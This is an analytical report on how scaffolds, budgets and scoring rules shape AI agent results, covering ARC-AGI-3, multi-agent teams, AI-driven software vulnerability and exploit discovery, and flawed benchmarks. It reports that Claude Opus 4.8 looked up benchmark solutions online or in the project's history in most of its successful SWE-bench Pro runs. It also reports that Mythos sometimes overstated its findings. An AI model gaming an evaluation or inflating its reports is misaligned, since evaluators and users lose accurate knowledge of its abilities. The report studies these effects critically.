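The clearest recent measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

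With the Standard harness, which is the same for all models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces earlier material with a shorter version (compaction).

The two headline scores came from runs with different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter at a cost of $17,332. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. On this benchmark, keeping what the model had already worked out raised its score more than letting it think longer about each move.

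OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% and wrote one-sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models were better than their scores suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that the effect can be large.

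In ARC-AGI-3, the model discovers the rules as it plays, so discarding its reasoning can also discard the rules it has worked out. Models did well without their earlier reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, but there the prompt contained everything they needed for the next addition.

Astra's result suggests that a low score in one scaffold may greatly understate what a model can do, and this could be true of open-weight models too. Retaining reasoning doesn't require a closed model, because whoever runs an open-weight model can keep its reasoning text. But the model that gained 36 points was already one of the strongest available, and better scaffolds might not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. If a better scaffold raised a weaker model from 20% to 50% and a stronger one from 60% to 95%, the weaker model would become far more useful, but the gap would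 grow from 40 points to 45. ARC Prize's comparison covers one closed model, so it can't show whether open-weight models would gain more or less.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

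### Combining strong and weak models

Open-weight models were already close to closed ones on basic agent skills in early 2026, according to LangChain, which makes the Deep Agents scaffold. LangChain's *Open Models have crossed a threshold* (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026) tested five models in that scaffold with 138 short tests.

| Model | Tests passed | File operations | Tool use | Price per million output tokens |
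|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 94 | 100% | 82% | $3.15 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 85 | 92% | 87% | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100% | 87% | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 92% | 79% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 100% | 76% | $15.00 |

GLM-5 passed more tests than GPT-5.4 and six fewer than Claude, a difference that could easily be chance. The open-weight models were weaker in some other categories, such as summarising, where both scored 60% and the closed models scored between 80% and 100%.

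LangChain wrote the tests itself and benefits if customers find cheap models usable in its software. The post's accuracy scores are also about four points lower than its counts of passed tests imply. More importantly, the tests cover basic skills, not long tasks.

Trivedy and Daugherty suggest using a closed frontier model to plan a task and an open-weight model to carry it out. Their software lets a user switch models mid-session. They give no results for this approach and list tests of a closed model directing open-weight ones as future work.

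In the earlier example of 99 easy steps and one hard one, a weak model alone completes the task 36% of the time. If a stronger model takes over the hard step and succeeds at it 90% of the time, the completion rate rises to 82%. If each step costs 1 unit with the weak model and 20 with the stronger one, the task costs 119 units using both, compared with 100 for the weak model alone and 2,000 for the stronger model alone.

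To get this saving, the scaffold has to identify which step is hard. It could have the strong model plan the task and mark the difficult steps, or it could let the weak model try everything first and call the strong one only when a verifier rejects the result. For the second approach, suppose an attempt costs *c* with the weak model and *C* with the strong one, and the weak model succeeds with probability *p*. If the verifier is free and always right, the average cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*C*, which is cheaper than always using the strong model if *p* is greater than *c*/*C*.

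If a weak model succeeds half of the time and a strong model runs only when the weak one fails, the average cost per task is $6.53, based on AISI's costs of $0.28 and $12.50 per attempt. If the strong model would succeed on 80% of all tasks, the combined success rate is between 80% and 100%, depending on how many tasks both models fail.

Handing over work also has drawbacks that this formula leaves out. The strong model has to read the record before it can continue, and it can't use the weak model's cache. If the verifier misses an error, the strong model isn't called to correct it. A plan from a strong model is useful only if the weak model can follow it.

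### When more agents do worse

Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents that exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinating agent directed the others. In the third, all the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total budget of turns. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, all with closed models.

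The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a team, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and other sources. A single agent ran out of turns before covering enough. On PlanCraft, which requires planning in Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%.

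In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team of agents given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of their shared budget.

Teams made little difference on office tasks, and the best kind of team raised the web research score by only a relative 9%. All four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software. On command-line tasks, results ranged from a relative gain of 2% to a loss of 19%. The researchers used only 20 tasks per combination for software and command-line work, so small differences in those results mean little.

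Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that weaker models may gain more from teamwork. The evidence is limited because the benchmarks differ in structure as well as difficulty, and the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The study did not test open-weight models.

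Separate agents without a coordinator did especially badly. By a measure based on the extra work that errors caused, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. But the separate agents' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The separate agents in this study did not vote or check one another, so their results are not evidence against voting systems such as MAKER.

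In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Here too, the improvement over a single agent was often minimal, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). About 42% of the failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from poor communication, including agents working from conflicting assumptions. The rest involved faulty checks or stopping at the wrong time. Changing the prompts was not enough to fix these problems.

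Discussion between agents can also spread mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in fields including medicine, finance and coding. Many of the problems first appeared after the agents saw one another's answers. Some groups agreed too early, and others dropped a correct answer that only a minority gave. Agents that read one another's answers before voting also lose some of the independence that makes voting useful.

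## Can weaker models find serious software flaws when a system guides them?

Small open-weight models can find some serious flaws in widely used software when a system chooses the code they see and filters their reports. They miss other flaws that stronger models find, and without filtering they report many flaws that do not exist. Most of the evidence comes from a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which most of the companies that ran tests sell security products.

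Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws and had written working exploits, or attacks that use a flaw, for some of them. Several security companies soon replied that cheaper models could find the same flaws, which would make the restriction less useful.

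Anthropic's simple scaffold kept the target program on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the most promising. They could read code, run the program and test their suspicions, and a final agent judged whether each report was real and important. The scaffold also had an excellent verifier for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted space: AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects such errors while the program runs. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from the older Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

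Two old flaws became the main test cases. The 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system is a fairly ordinary mistake. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copies data from the network into a space that can be too small, which could let an outsider take over the server. The 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system lets an outsider crash the machine. It is much subtler, because it appears only when a missing check and an arithmetic overflow combine to produce a seemingly impossible condition. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

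### Five stages of the work

The best-known reply came from Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divides the work into five stages: searching a large body of code for parts worth examining, detecting flaws in a given part, sorting real flaws from false alarms, patching the flaws and, in some cases, building an exploit.

Searching more of the code gives a system more chances to find flaws. A cheap model can check every file, while the user of an expensive one usually has to choose which files to check. Detecting a flaw takes knowledge of common mistakes and, for subtle flaws, several steps of reasoning about one piece of code. A model can often do this in a single call, so errors are less likely to compound.

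To sort reports, a model has to recognise when suspicious-looking code is safe. For memory errors, a crash detector can do much of the sorting. But nothing crashes when a program lets one customer read another's records, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work on flaws of that kind. Patching means removing the flaw without breaking anything else, which the program's own tests can partly confirm. Building an exploit usually takes longest and can require many steps that depend on one another, so small differences between models can add up the most there. Running the finished exploit on a test machine quickly shows whether it works.

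Success at one of these stages is therefore weak evidence of success at another. The tests in the dispute mostly covered detection, and hardly any covered patching.

### Eight models and one function

For his first test, Fort isolated the code containing each of the two flaws and gave it to small, cheap models in a single call without tools. For FreeBSD, he also specified in the prompt that the function handles data from the network and which value an outsider controls. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Most of the eight were open-weight, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed.

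The same models differed sharply on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the full chain of errors and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 identified part of the chain. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as secure.

The rankings changed again on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is harmless. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 correctly labelled it safe, but GPT-OSS-120b and most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that Fort tried did not. He concludes that ability in security is "jagged" and does not rise smoothly with size or price. This test is weak evidence for that, since it is a single well-known exercise that was probably in the models' training data. Fort first ran it in May 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 now pass.

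Critics objected that Fort had told the models where to look. His OpenBSD prompt suggested that the models consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search to similar pieces of code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much narrowing the search helps. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in just the function that contained it. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that Semgrep classes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each had eight attempts.

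No model fully identified either flaw from the whole file. On the OpenBSD file, Opus missed the faulty function in all eight runs. Qwen mentioned it every time but made it the main finding only once. When given only that function, Opus named most parts of the OpenBSD flaw in seven runs and all of them in one. Gemini missed the flaw every time. DeepSeek described the whole flaw in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

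Semgrep's scoring was strict. On the isolated FreeBSD function, Opus and GPT-5.4 named the right function as their main finding in all eight runs, but they explained the danger by a different mechanism from the one required for full marks. A developer would probably have found those reports useful. Narrowing the code also helped the same models a great deal, which supports part of Fort's argument. A scaffold could get some of this benefit without knowing where the flaw is by presenting every function in turn, but it would also collect false alarms from the functions that have no flaw.

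Within two days of Fort's post, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the original and repaired code through his models, three times each in most cases. Every model found the flaw in the original every time, but the six models with a full set of runs also called the repaired code vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable in every run, so their answers were no help in telling whether the flaw was there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time.

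### Why false alarms matter so much

Real flaws are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false reports than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model flags 70% of those files and 5% of the rest. It would flag 14 files that have a serious flaw and about 1,750 that don't.

| | Files | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a real flaw | 20 | 70% | 14 |
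| Without one | 34,980 | 5% | 1,749 |
| Total | 35,000 | | 1,763 |

About one in 126 of the reports describes a real flaw. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, reviewing them all would take about 440 hours, or more than 31 hours for each real flaw.

A model that detected every flaw would add only six true reports and leave all 1,749 false ones. A second check that discarded 90% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones would help far more, leaving about 13 real flaws among roughly 190 reports. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.04% for half the reports to be true.

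The assumed 5% false-positive rate is low for models without a verifier. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports rates of 15% to 46% for frontier models judging single functions. At 15%, the illustration would have more than 5,200 false reports. The study promotes its own specialised model, whose 9.7% rate would still produce about 3,400. Its benchmark may also be harder than ordinary code, much of which contains nothing suspicious, so rates in practice could be lower.

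Outside reviewers confirmed most of the Mythos Preview reports they checked, but they checked only a small share. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real. The rate may differ for the other 21,119, especially since Anthropic said in April that it was sending the most severe findings for review first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's published examples are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

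### A scanner for 35,000 files

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about isolated code by building a scanner that examines every file. First, a model writes a briefing on the file, including its purpose and where outside data enters. A second model call then looks for flaws, with the briefing and examples of common mistakes in its prompt. Finally, each report goes through several rounds of sceptical review, which use text searches of the whole code base, and a last call decides whether to keep it.

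The scanner has no agent loop. The model never chooses what to look at next or runs the program, so no crash detector can confirm its reports.

Fort ran the scanner on two versions of the file, one with the FreeBSD flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The table compares three open-weight models' results with their earlier results on the isolated function.

| Model | Function alone: found flaw | Function alone: accepted repair | Scanner: found flaw | Scanner: accepted repair |
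|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b became much better at accepting the repaired code. The models found the real flaw somewhat less often, as expected given that they now had to read a 1,653-line file and their reports had to pass the review. For the repaired file, Fort counted only reports of this particular flaw, so the scores do not show how many other false reports the models made about that file.

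Fort then ran the scanner over the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files with 7.5 million lines of code. He used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, for every stage. After ten hours, hundreds of reports remained after the scanner's own sorting, and Fort says some were wrong. AISLE ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30–40 using coding assistants. Some of these were real, but Fort doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't calculate the share of reports that were correct.

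He lists two confirmed bugs in the file-sharing code where Mythos Preview had found its flaw, and says a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. The scan also found a 26-year-old memory error in networking code. AISLE reproduced the error with AddressSanitizer, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was.

Open-weight models made none of these discoveries, but they could probably have made at least one. When Fort gave them the file with the 26-year-old error, GPT-OSS-120b found it in all four runs, GPT-OSS-20b in all three and Qwen3 32B in two of three. AISLE chose the file because a small model had already found something in it, so the test favours small models.

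The scanner's limits were clearer in a test on flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably found only a handful, and every model missed some of them. Fort chose one flaw because the models found it most reliably. On that flaw, the three open-weight models each succeeded in two of three runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three and GPT-5.4-nano in one. He expects this approach to miss many of AISLE's more complex discoveries.

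All the scans and model comparisons cost under $100 in API fees, not counting the time AISLE spent on review. Fort argues that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to choose where to look. This can be true only for flaws that a cheap model has some chance of detecting.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) also suggests that sorting can keep the number of reports manageable. It tested whether ten models in a shared scaffold could find flaws that AI systems had previously discovered. After four passes, there were only three or four distinct reports for each flaw found. However, the benchmark supplied the files that contained the flaws, so the models never had to search thousands of sound files. Repeated sorting accounted for most of the attributed cost. The models found flaws in JavaScript and PHP applications fairly well but did worse on large C programs,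 where the evidence for a flaw often lies outside the file being examined.

AISLE's commercial system has since found flaws that Mythos Preview missed. curl, a data-transfer program, is among the most heavily audited open-source projects. On 24 August 2026, its founder reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more in it. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then found six flaws that received official identifiers. Before the review was complete, the founder had counted 29 reports from AISLE. AISLE uses a range of models, so this is evidence for its system and not for open-weight models in particular.

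### The same flaw in different systems

Another security company, Vidoc, tested closed models in the OpenCode scaffold. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc explains that the model under test first divided a file into chunks, then a separate agent examined each chunk and could also read other files. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, one of which was the faulty function, so Vidoc did not need to know where the flaw was.

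Together with the other tests, this allows a comparison of results for the same FreeBSD flaw.

| Test | What the model received | Runs that identified the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Whole file, simple prompt | GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 |
| Semgrep | Function alone, simple prompt | GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security | Whole file, split by the model into chunks | GPT-5.4: 3 of 3 |
| Fort | Whole file, three-stage scanner | GPT-5.4: 3 of 3; GPT-OSS-120b: 3 of 3 |

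The companies scored the results in their own ways, and there were few runs. But GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2 of 8 runs with a simple prompt and 6 of 6 in the two more structured systems, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the scanner, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b did as well as GPT-5.4.

The choice of model also mattered in Vidoc's tests. Using the same workflow, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found a certificate-checking flaw in the encryption library Botan in every run, but neither fully reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

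Niels Provos had a personal interest in the OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code in 1998. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes a workflow in which a coordinating agent decides which specialised agent to call next. The coordinator relies on a journal of the investigation and doesn't read the target's code. The journal is kept on disk, so each agent can start with a fresh context and read what it needs. The agents look for possible flaws by reading the code, then try to confirm them by running tests.

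In an early version of this workflow, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not demonstrate it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash. He later improved the workflow, replaced Anthropic's models with the open-weight GLM-5.1, and ran it on a different program. GLM-5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and wrote a test that confirmed it.

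This is the best evidence here that an open-weight model can carry out a whole search in an agent loop. However, the target changed along with the model, so the comparison was not controlled, and Provos does not say how many searches failed. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per run, compared with roughly 10 million for Opus or Sonnet. A run cost around $30 with GLM-5.1 or Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A small distilled version of Qwen 3.5 could not operate the workflow at all.

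### Holding the system or the model fixed

Semgrep later studied access-control flaws, in which a program returns a record without checking that the user has permission to see it. It measured performance with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that a model finds). The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

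In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 20% in a general coding agent and 61% in Semgrep's own system, which lists the places where a program accepts requests and directs the model to each one. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% in a simple scaffold, slightly more than the 37% Opus 4.6 scored in Claude Code. The other open-weight models scored between 17% and 23%. Semgrep had an interest in its own system doing well, and it made only one run on one dataset.

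Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on 144 real flaws of the same kind. Mythos found 20 of them, for a recall of 13.9% and a precision of 80%. GLM-5.2 did slightly better on both measures, and Kimi K3 had a recall of 24.4%. Claude Opus 5, the best closed model run without Semgrep's system, had a recall of 38.2%.

These figures do not show that GLM-5.2 is better than Mythos at finding such flaws. Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, so the product could account for much of Mythos's low score. GLM-5.2's F1 score was 39% in June and 27% in August. Semgrep says its choice of matching rule had changed the results so much that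 it was repeating the tests.

Hacktron, another security company, tested different models in the same system. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on 15 flaws in Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback. Fider's maintainers had already fixed these flaws. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

| Model | System | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical flaws found, of 3 |
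|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 8 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 3 | 0 |

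DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's system found one more flaw than GPT-5.5 did in Codex, but three fewer than GPT-5.5 did in Hacktron's system. One critical flaw let an outsider take over accounts without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it, and GPT-5.5 found it only in Hacktron's system. Every open-weight model missed it in that system.

Pedhapati and colleagues conclude that some flaws are beyond a given model and that "no harness changes that". This is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it, because they tried the open-weight models in one system, and a model that misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt.

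*VulnGym* (2026) tested open-weight models in several scaffolds, and all of them did poorly on its hard cases. On one detection measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 22.6% in OpenHands and 9.7% in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 did better in Claude Code, scoring 12.9% there and 6.5% in OpenHands. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 31 cases, so each difference amounts to a few flaws.

Open-weight models can also complement one another. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* (Lebovic, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek was weaker overall but approached the targets differently, and the two models together succeeded more often than either alone.

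### Building exploits

The model made a much larger difference when the task was to turn a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a separate benchmark of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, with one run on each, Mythos took full control of ten targets and Opus took control of none. However, Mythos failed to remotely exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws it found, despite several thousand scans.

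Anthropic reported these results about its own models. But it also describes a similar pattern on the independently built ExploitBench, where every tested model could at least reach or trigger the flaws it was given, but few got much further.

AISLE's tests do not contradict this. Fort asked models to explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers were often plausible, but none had to build an exploit. He also gave them an obstacle that Mythos had overcome. None proposed Mythos's solution, and AISLE did not test their alternatives. Fort thinks Mythos stands apart in inventing ways past such obstacles, though he expects the gap to narrow when other models have tools. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's exploit either, and Provos designed his workflow only to find flaws.

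In July, Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. A month later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though it remained well behind the newer Mythos 5. That gain came with a new model, and none of the tests by AISLE, Semgrep, Hacktron or Provos showed a better system producing a comparable gain in an older open-weight model.

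Fort argues that defenders need exploits much less often than they need reliable detection, sorting and patching. Provos partly disagrees, because he considers it essential to demonstrate a flaw by running code. He finds that reports based on reading alone contain too many false alarms. A demonstration that triggers a flaw is usually much easier to build than a full exploit, and GLM-5.1 built one such demonstration. To judge how serious that flaw was, Provos himself worked out what an attacker could do with it, using Opus 4.7, which he considered a stronger model for analysis of that depth.

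Most of these systems also still include human experts. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), security vendors found that even the strongest models worked best alongside experienced researchers who could check the models' findings. One vendor, XBOW, found Mythos extremely powerful at auditing source code but weaker at validating exploits, and said the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

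## What do benchmark scores of a single model leave out?

An agent's benchmark score depends on the scaffold, budget and scoring rule as well as the model. Changing any of the first three can raise or lower the score even if the model stays the same.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show an extreme scaffold effect. The effect is often smaller in ordinary programming work. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) compares results for Claude Opus 4.5 in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. The scores ranged from 45.9% in SWE-agent to 51.8% in Auggie, a difference of about 43 tasks. Joobandi's company makes Auggie.

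A model's score also depends on its time budget. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an IT company's review of the model's security results, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of them with a two-hour budget and 130 with six hours. Claude Fable 5 solved 181 in two hours, so comparing that figure with GLM-5.3's six-hour result would understate the gap between the models.

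A score can also depend on how much the evaluator tells the agent. In CyberGym, the agent must produce an input that triggers a known flaw. The test has four levels, which give the agent different amounts of information about the flaw. GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands scaffold succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most, according to noze.

Scoring rules can make a model look better or worse than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed early attack stages but got no credit for them under a pass-or-fail rule, so it scored no better than a model that did nothing.

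ExploitBench gives credit for such partial progress through 16 flags that an agent can capture. But noze reports that, depending on the model, only 36.4% to 83.1% of captured flags came from exploiting the intended flaw. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though an attacker may not care which one works. Counting crashes would be even more misleading. CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, which led to nine confirmed flaws.

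### When every model scores above 90%

When all the leading models score above 90%, the small gaps between them may be due to chance. On a test with 500 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between scores of 92% and 94% is about 3.2 points, so the test cannot reliably show which model is better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of a later generation of models may spread out again.

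One study of 60 language benchmarks measured saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones more often than newer ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less prone to saturation. Keeping the test data private made little difference, though only four of the 60 were private.

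The share of nearly half depends on debatable choices. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a benchmark's ceiling because nobody knows the true one. Their index therefore mostly measures how close the top scores are to each other. They also calculate the noise from the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A test with 500 questions then counts as if it had about 22, which makes scores harder to tell apart. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

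*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler rule and counts a benchmark as saturated if the best model's score exceeds the median model's by less than 5% of the score range. By that rule, GPQA Diamond is saturated for the five models in the earlier table of CAISI's results, but PortBench is not.

Saturation also affects which scores developers publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers of several frontier models no longer report scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, now that multiple models have passed 90 on it. Indian models have some of their strongest published results on that test. Readers therefore can't conclude from a missing score that a frontier model is weak, or from a high score that a smaller model has caught up.

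### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty tasks can keep the highest score achievable in practice well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix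 that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other problems.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had picked hard tasks, so the 59.4% rate cannot be assumed for the other 362. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

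OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. After closer review, OpenAI's agents and researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%).

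Scores can be too low if the tests are too strict, or if the prompt is misleading or omits a requirement. They can also be too high, because an incomplete solution can pass when the tests hardly check the requested feature. The engineers considered such weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so by their count the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain about 69 of those. The model may have passed the rest by guessing or remembering what the tests required, or by finding the original solution, or the engineers may have judged some sound tasks broken.

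No independent group checked the Pro audit's verdicts. OpenAI designed the audit, used its own coding agents in it and competes on the benchmark. People reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit could have missed faults in the other tasks.

### Looking up answers and remembering them

Many benchmark tasks come from public software, and their original solutions are public too. An agent can find a solution during a run, or a model can reproduce it from its training data.

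Looking up the solution is the easier problem to prevent. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports that researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the web or the project's stored history in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access. The score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7 points, according to GMagazine.

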